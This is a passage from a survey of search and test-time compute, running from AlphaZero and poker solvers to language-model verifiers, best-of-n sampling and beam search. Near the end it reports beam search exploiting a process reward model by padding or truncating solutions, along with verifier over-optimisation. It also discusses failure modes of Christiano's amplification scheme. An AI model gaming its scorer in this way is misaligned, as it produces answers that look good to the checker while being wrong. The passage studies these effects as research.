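The loop also worked in games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that used the same loss, trained a separate network for each game and scored a draw as 0. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then a champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of TPUs. It won their 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion program in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

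Researchers later used chess to test how much search a network could replace. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, ignoring which moves the humans had played. They had Stockfish 16 search every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds and estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

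This network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have done so by memorising, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero solved with search.

The same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish. It often moved aimlessly in won positions because many moves looked equally winning, so when its top five moves all scored above 99 percent, it used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

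A tournament among the programs measured the remaining gaps on a single scale:

| Program | Network proposing moves | Network judging moves or positions | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) |
| 270-million-weight transformer | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher, Stockfish) |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Search added more than 400 rating points to every program here. The gaps between playing with and without search look much smaller in chess than in Go, but this doesn't show that chess networks learned more from search, because frequent draws compress chess ratings and 400 simulations is a modest search.

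The transformer learned once from a fixed teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues think such a network is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Leela's networks, by contrast, kept improving through self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from a list for chess programs and can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

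More search doesn't always make up for weaker judgement of positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer network, saved a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation stayed at a winning level for over a hundred moves. A player has to recognise a fortress, because nothing decisive happens in one however far ahead the player searches.

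### Absorbing the search procedure

AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to predict the results of its searches. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues also taught a network to carry out a search itself. They began with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, trained only on text records of board games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. For chess, it learned to make these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations.

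In *external search*, a separate program runs the tree search and calls the model for priors and values. The model also works out the position that follows each move, so the search doesn't need the rules of the game while it runs. The model's rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations, 3,157 with 1,000 and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings are approximate, because the researchers anchored them to Stockfish's blitz ratings and their program was too slow for blitz. The gain of nearly 300 points is easier to trust than the ratings themselves, since the weights were the same throughout.

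In *internal search*, the model writes out a search tree as text before it chooses a move. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees annotated by Stockfish into text and trained the model to produce such trees. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In one position, the model first preferred a move to d6. After writing out three lines a step further, it found a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its playing strength rose with the length of the text it was told to write. The model had learned a search method during training, but it still had to spend inference-time compute each time it used that method.

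This was a single round of learning from an existing engine, and the researchers describe relying on that engine as a limitation. They leave open how to build a good value function for ordinary conversation.

### Amplification and distillation

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) described it in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* as an example of a scheme he had been developing for other reasons. In his reading, the tree search *amplifies* the network by calling it many times to reach a better decision than a single call would give. Training then *distils* that decision into the network. As the network improves, so do the decisions reached by searching with it, which gives the network a better target to train on.

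Christiano wanted to replace the tree search with a method suited to open questions. A model might split a question into parts, as in the earlier example of pineapples in Denmark, or call itself repeatedly on a shared page of notes to "think longer" about a problem. In the fuller version of the scheme, a model first learns to imitate a person answering questions. The person then answers harder questions by delegating parts to copies of the model, and the next model learns from those better answers.

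Christiano hoped this would be safe because it might preserve the model's goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and it isn't clear how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's loop instead needs a way to improve on the current policy. If the starting model has the goal of doing what people want, and thinking longer preserves that goal, each round should produce a more capable model with the same goal. The human examples were meant to supply the intentions, and the loop was meant to raise the model's ability well beyond human level, so Christiano wasn't relying on imitation to limit that ability.

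Both steps of the cycle, amplification and distillation, could fail. Christiano says that a tree search pursuing a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, so the plan depends on finding an amplification step that does. Many well-meaning copies can also produce a harmful result together if none of them understands the whole. A commenter on his post objected that distilling with an arbitrary training step is not safe, and considered making it safe the hardest part of the plan.

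### What the loop depends on

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its search required the exact rules of Go. It used them to determine which moves were legal and what position each would produce, so it considered only positions that could occur in a real game. Business planners have no such guarantee because they have to guess how customers and rivals will respond.

The method also needed an indisputable final score. Even in Go, the usual human scoring methods don't give a clear answer if a game ends before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories, as an untrained program's games often would. DeepMind therefore used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal scoring method, and ended any game that reached 722 moves. The final score stops errors from building up. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search will steer towards it, the program will start losing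 those games, and the results will correct its estimate.

Only hardware limited the supply of games. One network played both sides, so it always had an opponent of about equal strength. Each of the 29 million games in the long training run provided moves to imitate and a result to predict, without anyone having to label them.

Christiano's scheme has no equivalent of a game's final score. Another commenter on his post noted that a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a model consulting copies of itself gets no such signal. A reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Human answers to the smallest questions provide some grounding, but only while people are still producing training data. If all the copies share a mistaken belief, the combined answer will probably contain it too, and the next model will learn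 it as an improvement.

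## Trading thinking time against training in poker, Hex and Diplomacy, 2017–2022

AlphaGo and its successors used search in games where two opponents both see the whole board. In 2017 it was unclear whether search would help as much when players hide information or need each other's cooperation, and nobody had measured how much training a given amount of search could replace. Over the next five years, work on poker, Hex and the negotiation game Diplomacy partly answered these questions. It also produced a cleaner test than AlphaGo of what search adds to networks trained only on human play.

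### Searching when cards are hidden

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each and bet any amount while five shared cards appear in stages. A player doesn't know the full position, because it depends on the opponent's cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show that this breaks ordinary tree search. Only Player 1 sees how the coin lands. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. Or she can let Player 2 guess the side, in which case she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

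Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time. Playing on is then worth the same to Player 1 as selling, whichever side came up, and she averages zero. If he always guessed heads, she could average 75 cents. If the sale prices were swapped so that tails was the lucky side, Player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the guessing game itself would be unchanged. The best play in one part of the game depends on what the opponent could have earned in another part, so a program can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation.

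Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out its strategy in stages because the full game has $10^{161}$ decision points, too many to solve directly. Before the match, it used self-play to compute a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, it built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, called the *subgame*, and solved that.

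The basic safe method keeps the new solution consistent with the rest of the game by letting an imagined opponent choose, for each hand he might hold, whether to enter the subgame or take what that hand would have earned him against the blueprint. The solver therefore has to defend against all his possible hands, and the result is no easier to beat than the blueprint. The program can repeat this as the hand goes on. Earlier programs treated a $101 bet as a $100 bet if the blueprint covered only the latter, while the new method works out a reply to the actual bet. Each subgame ran to the end of the hand, which took too much computation to solve early on, so Libratus played the first half of the game from a stored table, according to Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

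In January 2017 Libratus beat four of the best heads-up professionals over 120,000 hands, with 99.98 percent statistical significance. Two years earlier the Carnegie Mellon group's program Claudico had lost to four top professionals by 9.1 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands. Search during play doesn't account for all of that improvement, because Libratus also repaired its strategy where opponents had looked for weaknesses, according to Microsoft's summary of a talk by Sandholm. Libratus learned entirely from self-play, so its win isn't direct evidence about the imitation ceiling.

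Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, played six-player poker and searched only part of the way to the end of the game. Stopping early creates another problem, which Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* illustrates with a version of rock-paper-scissors where results involving scissors count double. The best mix is 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. Against an opponent who plays this mix, all three moves are worth zero on average. A search that stopped after the player's own move and used those zeros would rate the best mix no higher than 80 percent rock and 10 percent each of the others, which loses an average of 0.6 points a game to an opponent who always plays paper. Brown and colleagues solved this by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops,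 so that an unbalanced strategy does badly inside the search as well.

In June 2019 Pluribus beat 15 top professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five at a time. It cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. Libratus had cost about $100,000 to train and needed 1,200 cores.

### The 100,000-fold estimate

Brown's best-known figure from this work comes from his 2024 talk *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, in which he said that about 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved his poker program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, he traces the scaling result to a "medium-sized poker game" in the 2017 paper.

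That paper measures *exploitability*, the amount a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent who knew it. The "model" is a stored strategy, and its size depends on how many groups the program sorts card combinations into. A selection of the results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, using the search method that did best in most of the tests:

| Test game | Groups | Without search | With search |
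|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, search improved the 200-group strategy almost as much as using 150 times more groups did. In turn hold'em, it helped much more than a hundredfold increase in groups did. Each tenfold increase there cut exploitability by about 29 percent. If that trend continued, matching the benefit of search would take about 180,000 times as many groups for the 200-group strategy and about 44,000 times as many for the 20,000-group strategy. Brown's figure falls between these estimates and probably comes from a similar extrapolation.

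The extrapolation is shaky. Starting from 20,000 groups, it calls for nearly 900 million, but at that stage turn hold'em has only about 55 million card combinations for each sequence of bets. Giving each combination its own group would lose nothing, so the trend has to steepen well before 900 million. Exploitability also measures losses in the worst case, so it is a poor guide to winnings against professionals. The 100,000 is best read as a rough figure for one poker game, in which the part left to play was small enough to solve in detail.

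Search could also do harm. One simpler method assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint before the search began. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, this method raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off more directly in Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used for expert iteration. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved copies of each network at intervals, which gave him 2,800 players, and had them play each other in about 700 million games. Hex suits the study because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could set perfect play at 0 Elo and measure how far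 below it each network fell.

With the search held at 64 positions per move, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. Jones then took saved networks for the 9 by 9 board and varied the search from 1 position to 512. A network with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about fifteen times as many positions. If that rate held over the whole range, increasing the search from 1 position to 512 improved play as much as increasing training compute about 200-fold.

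Jones had expected search to be much cheaper than training, and the near-equal rate surprised him. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But the rate compares multiples of two budgets that can differ enormously in size. Suppose training costs $T$ and one game costs a millionth of that. To reach the higher strength over $N$ games, one can train ten times as much or search fifteen times as much:

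$$\text{more training: } 10T + N\,\frac{T}{10^6} \qquad\qquad \text{more search: } T + 15N\,\frac{T}{10^6}$$

For a single game, extra training costs $9T$ and extra search costs 14 millionths of $T$, so search is over 600,000 times cheaper. The two plans cost the same at about 640,000 games. Over ten million games, the heavily trained player costs $20T$ in total and the searching player $151T$. Someone who needs one very good answer should therefore buy search, and someone serving millions of users should train. (The sum assumes that the better-trained network costs no more to run, which fails if it is also larger.)

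More search could make up for less training only up to a point. For each saved network, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, rising steeply and then levelling off. Jones measured this trade-off on one board size of one simple game, with networks that had learned from self-play. The experiment also couldn't show how far search can take a player past human level, because perfect play was its upper limit.

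### Search over a human policy

For the imitation ceiling, the more relevant experiment starts with networks that have learned only from people and then adds search with the weights fixed. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Unlike AlphaGo's, their value networks also came from human games. They wanted programs that play well and still play like people, and in Diplomacy they wrote that goal as a single quantity for the search to maximise:

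$$\mathcal{U}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the search produces, $u(a)$ the expected result of move $a$, and $\tau$ the policy learned from humans. The second term penalizes moving away from the human policy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For a single player choosing among fixed values, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. The three moves from the AlphaGo example have human probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. For these moves, the best move's probability rises from 10 percent to only 15 percent with $\lambda = 1$, but to 91 percent with $\lambda = 0.1$. A move that humans never play has $\tau = 0$, so its probability stays at zero whatever its value.

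In chess and Go, AlphaGo's selection rule already makes a similar trade-off, and the exploration constant $c$ controls how strongly the search favours the human prior. Jacob and colleagues therefore ran ordinary tree search with 50 simulations per move and varied $c$. Maia1900, the strongest of their three chess networks, was trained on about 10 million Lichess games between players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go network was trained on about 73,000 professional games.

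Search made both networks better at predicting human moves. Maia1900's accuracy rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent at the best setting, and the Go network's from 57.8 to 58.5. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to planning, because strong human players also look ahead. In chess, the gain was larger for higher-rated players. When search was constrained least to stay close to the network's own predictions, accuracy dropped below that of the network alone. In 1,000-game matches against the same network without search, search won over 90 percent of games at some settings while still predicting human moves better.

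A 90 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. Maia1900 alone plays hundreds of points below the people it imitates, so the gain would bring it roughly to their level, which is far below a grandmaster's. The researchers played no games against humans, and none of their settings is known to have surpassed the best human players. Fifty simulations is also a tiny search (AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in training), and the researchers did not test how strong the all-human player could become with a large one.

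### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders at the same time. No one can do well alone for long, so players have to cooperate with people they may later betray. In "no-press" Diplomacy they can't talk and must signal through their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network on more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). A later program, SearchBot, reached human level by adding one turn of look-ahead to networks trained on human games.

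Jacob and colleagues added their penalty to the same kind of look-ahead. For each player, the program takes up to 30 likely moves from the human policy, estimates how combinations of them would turn out, and adjusts everyone's choices until they are roughly consistent with one another. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 percent more than search with no penalty. Staying close to human moves can help in Diplomacy because a player gains from anticipating the others' moves and being understood by them, whereas in chess it is a handicap once a program can see better moves.

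An earlier program, DORA, learned a two-player version of Diplomacy through self-play without human data and became superhuman at it, but it played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore used the human policy as an anchor during self-play training as well as during search. Their program, Diplodocus, modeled other players as staying close to human habits but was allowed to stray further itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two versions of it came first and third by Elo. Diplodocus also had a good deal of further training, so the result can't be credited to adding search to imitation alone.

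Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game, including negotiation with people in ordinary language. It chose its moves by the same human-anchored planning, and those moves then guided the messages its language model wrote to the other players. An interviewer in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) placed it in the top 10 percent of human players, which is expert level but some way short of the best human.

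### What researchers expected of language models

Brown, who had worked on Cicero as well as the poker programs, thought language models were missing what had made those programs strong. In February 2023 he pointed out that labs were scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. If models could use extra computation while answering, he said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), "you can get huge, huge gains". The obstacle was that the methods used in poker and Go were specific to those games. Subgame solving needs exact rules and a list of the hands an opponent might hold, which a chatbot doesn't have when it answers a question.

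The game results also suggested that extra search helps much only if the underlying model is already good enough. Jones's weaker networks stopped improving however much they searched. Brown later made the same point to Latent Space, saying that a pigeon won't get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He doubted that extra thinking would have done much for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He had also been convinced that a general method for language models would take a long time to find, which proved too pessimistic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told him it might not be that hard.

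## Sampling many answers and checking them, 2021–2025

A Go program can play any line of moves to the end and use the rules to determine the winner. A language model's possible continuations also form a tree, with a branch for every next word, but no rule scores a finished proof or essay, and a half-finished solution is even harder to judge. Computer code is a partial exception, because a machine can run a program and check the output, though only once the program is complete. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, point out that changing a single character can completely change what a program does. Much of the early work on language models therefore sampled whole answers and focused on choosing among them.

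### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but even the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not. That version had 175 billion weights. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), accuracy rose only slowly with model size. The group roughly estimated by extrapolation that a fine-tuned model would need $10^{16}$ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the problems.

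The researchers instead trained a verifier, a second network that predicts whether a solution is correct. To create its training data, they had a fine-tuned model, the generator, write 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. With enough training problems, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The generator's weights stayed fixed while it sampled, but extra inference accounts for only part of the gain, because the verifier also had to be trained.

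More training could make the generator worse at supplying candidates. As Cobbe and colleagues trained the model on the same data repeatedly, its accuracy with a single answer kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked after a few passes and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its solutions were too similar. The AlphaGo team had similarly found that the policy that played better without search was worse at guiding the search.

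The researchers also suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly, because a large generator with a small verifier clearly beat a small generator with a large verifier. Wrong solutions can show the same cues. With models of 6 billion weights, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, probably because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

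### AlphaCode

Programming contests provide a checker that needs no training. Each problem comes with a small worked example, and the organisers judge submissions on a much larger set of hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode learned from public code on GitHub and then from people's solutions to contest problems. For a new problem, it generated many programs, ran each on the worked example and discarded those that gave the wrong output.

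This filter is weak. In one problem from Li and colleagues, the example has four yes-or-no cases, so a program that answered at random would pass it one time in sixteen. AlphaCode therefore also clustered the surviving programs by how they behaved on further inputs. Programs that behave alike probably share the same idea or bug, so submitting one from each of several groups wastes fewer attempts than submitting ten near-copies.

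AlphaCode solved 34.2 percent of problems it had not trained on, with at most ten submissions per problem. Earlier systems had solved 1 to 5 percent of problems in existing datasets. In simulations of ten contests with over 5,000 entrants each, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 percent. Its estimated rating of 1238 placed it in the top 28 percent of people who had competed in the previous six months. By the standards set out earlier, that is the level of a typical contestant and well below the best humans.

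Even the large test sets miss some mistakes. Li and colleagues found that in existing datasets, 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They generated additional tests for their own dataset, which cut this to 4 percent.

### Coverage

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the first section's example, where $p$ is 1 percent, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 299 give a 95 percent chance. If $p$ is one-tenth as large, reaching the same chance takes about ten times as many attempts, and no number is enough when $p$ is zero.

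Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows in practice. (The lead author is Bradley Brown, not Noam Brown of the poker programs.) One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56 percent at least once. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 percent, from a stronger system.

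Some issues must have been easy for the model and many others nearly hopeless. If every issue had had the same 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have covered 82 percent of them, but 250 attempts covered only 56 percent. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as one would expect if the problems' chances of success were spread evenly over powers of ten. Ten attempts then solve most problems with a 10 percent chance, a hundred attempts add most of those with a 1 percent chance, and so on. On SWE-bench Lite, each tenfold increase in attempts added about 17 percentage points on average. This growth must eventually slow because coverage can't exceed 100 percent.

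Brown and colleagues write that higher coverage translates directly into better performance when a program can check the answers. This is true of formal proofs, which anyone can run through a proof checker. For software repairs, it depends on whether the programmer has the tests. The benchmark's tests were written to go with a known fix, and a programmer facing a new bug would have to choose among 250 proposed repairs without them.

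### Choosing by vote

The simplest way to choose among many sampled solutions is to return the most common final answer, which requires no checker. This method is called majority voting or self-consistency, although the winning answer may have fewer than half the votes. It works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30 percent of solutions reach the right answer and the rest divide evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 7 percent, and a few dozen samples are usually enough for the right answer to win.

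Voting among samples converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong, extra samples only make the wrong result more certain. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to one problem, of which 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Across all the AIME problems, a vote among 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

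A language model can carry out something like a vote without drawing multiple answers if its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, is lowered. At temperature $T$, the program raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that in some chess position 40 percent of players find the best move, 30 percent make one mistake, and the other 30 percent make a different one. A model that imitates these players faithfully plays the best move 40 percent of the time at the usual temperature of 1, and 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

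Zhang and colleagues used this effect to explain how their chess model, trained only on records of games, could sometimes play better than everyone in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can have this result and supported the proof with experiments. The sampling works like a vote among the players the model imitates, in which errors that individuals make at different moments are outvoted by the others' better moves. This result contradicts the strictest form of the imitation ceiling, since it involves no verifier, search or training to win, and a low temperature requires no extra computation.

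Lowering the temperature can remove a mistake that is less common than the best move, but it reinforces a more common one. If the mistake in the example had attracted 40 percent of the players and the best move only 30 percent, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would have cut the chance of choosing the best move to 5 percent.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

To pick out a rare right answer, a system has to judge each solution on its merits. A verifier like Cobbe and colleagues' learns only from whether the final answer is correct, so it also learns to give high scores to bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a verifier on solutions in which people had marked every step as correct or not. Researchers call this *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which uses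 only final answers. A network trained with process supervision is a *process reward model*.

To compare step labels with outcome labels fairly, the group needed the same solutions labelled both ways. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and used a large step-scoring model in place of human markers. Small verifiers trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every amount of data. Outcome training did worst with labels from the answer key. It did noticeably better when the large model judged each solution as a whole, but still came behind step training. Lightman and colleagues preferred this second comparison because they thought their problem set, MATH, makes lucky right answers look like a bigger problem than they usually are. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step labels at about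 8 percent and notes that collecting them took a great deal of human labour.

That labour may not be necessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows as some power of the number of steps. That factor can still matter. If it grows as the square, for example, it is 400 for a 20-step solution. If step labels do better in practice, the training method is probably the cause, since the outcomes contain enough information. The paper also proves that a system able to finish partial solutions can derive good step scores from their outcomes. The system can complete a half-written solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer, much as Crazy Stone judged a Go position by playing it out.

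### Verifiers that make mistakes

A proof checker settles the matter, but most tasks have only fallible judges. In the first section's example, a checker that accepted every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones left equal numbers of each when the model was right 1 percent of the time. In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

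$$\frac{p}{p+\varepsilon(1-p)}$$

At $p$ = 0.1 percent and $\varepsilon$ = 1 percent, about 9 percent of accepted answers are correct. This share doesn't depend on the number of samples.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl and colleagues examine how imperfect checkers limit resampling. A system can in principle keep generating answers until one passes, and with a perfect checker that answer is right. But unit tests and language models acting as judges also pass some wrong solutions, so the risk of accepting one grows with each try. On a problem the model can't solve at all, a checker that passes 1 percent of wrong answers has a 95 percent chance of approving at least one in 299 tries. A system that stopped after ten tries would most likely report that it had no answer.

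Better checking helps far more here than more sampling. If a second check also passed 1 percent of wrong answers and its errors were independent of the first check's, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and at $p$ = 0.1 percent about 91 percent of accepted answers would be right. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, two sets of tests that both omit empty inputs will pass the same faulty programs.

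Ranking answers by a learned score can make larger samples do worse. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right, and one in a thousand is a wrong answer that the verifier scores above everything else. Best-of-n then succeeds if its sample contains a right answer and none of these top-scoring wrong answers. With 100 samples this happens 57 percent of the time. The chance peaks at about 72 percent near 240 samples and falls to 37 percent at 1,000, where the sample usually includes a top-scoring wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues' curve, which peaks at about 400 samples, has the same general shape.

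Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Hariri and colleagues cite studies of it, including a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues of reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In one case from their own data, Hariri and colleagues chose among answers from a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 by the average probability the model assigned to its own words. As the sample grew from 1 answer to 80, accuracy on contest problems fell from 75.6 percent to 65.8 percent, even though the larger samples contained a right answer much more often.

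### How far selection moves a model from its prior

The formula for how much best-of-n changes a model's behaviour is surprisingly simple. Write $F(y)$ for the chance that a random answer from the model scores lower than answer $y$. For $y$ to be chosen from $n$ samples, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, so selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by $nF(y)^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, the measure that Jacob and colleagues used as a penalty in their game programs:

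$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. It is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. (If answers can tie, it is somewhat less.)

Picking the best of $n$ answers can multiply the chance of any given answer by at most $n$. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing something as unusual as AlphaGo's move 37, the best of 1,000 could raise that to at most 1 in 10. The same bound applies to unwanted answers, so one with a one-in-a-billion chance would stay below one in a million even if the verifier gave it the highest score. This somewhat supports the hope that a system built on imitation will stay human-like, since every answer it returns is one the imitating model might have written on its first attempt.

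But the bound only limits how much selection can change the probabilities of answers, not how good the selected answers can be. The formula is the same whatever their quality, and a model's best proof in a thousand could be beyond what most mathematicians would ever write. The bound also applies only to a single choice among complete answers. Search over steps can move much further from the human prior, and do so quickly. If a system writes 50 steps and chooses the best of 10 candidates at each one, it writes only as much text as best-of-10 on whole solutions, yet the total divergence can reach about 70 nats instead of 1.4, and a particular solution can become up to $10^{50}$ times more likely.

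The only direct comparison with human work in this section concerns AlphaCode, which selected among whole programs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared its programs with human solutions and found an average similarity of 0.56 to the closest one, where identical programs score 1. Four programs for easy problems were exact copies of human code. AlphaCode's programs ran no faster than people's and used no less memory. These results fit a system that stays close to its examples, though similar text is only a rough sign of similar ability.

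### Spending computation where it helps

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem wastes computation on those that are easy or hopeless. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how to divide computation better, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

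They first compared best-of-n with *beam search*, which selects among solutions while they are still being written. Beam search samples several first steps, scores them with a process reward model, keeps the best few, and samples several continuations of each, repeating until the solutions are complete. They tried a reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, but best-of-n readily picked wrong solutions that this model scored highly, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM's looked different. They then trained their own reward model by completing partial solutions many times, as described above.

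Beam search clearly beat best-of-n when compute was limited, but its advantage shrank or disappeared as compute increased. On the easier problems, giving beam search more compute lowered its accuracy because it began to exploit the scorer, sometimes by padding solutions with repetitive, uninformative steps or by cutting them to one or two steps. A variant that looked several steps ahead before scoring performed worst for the same amount of compute. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on problems of medium to high difficulty, but neither method made much progress on the hardest ones.

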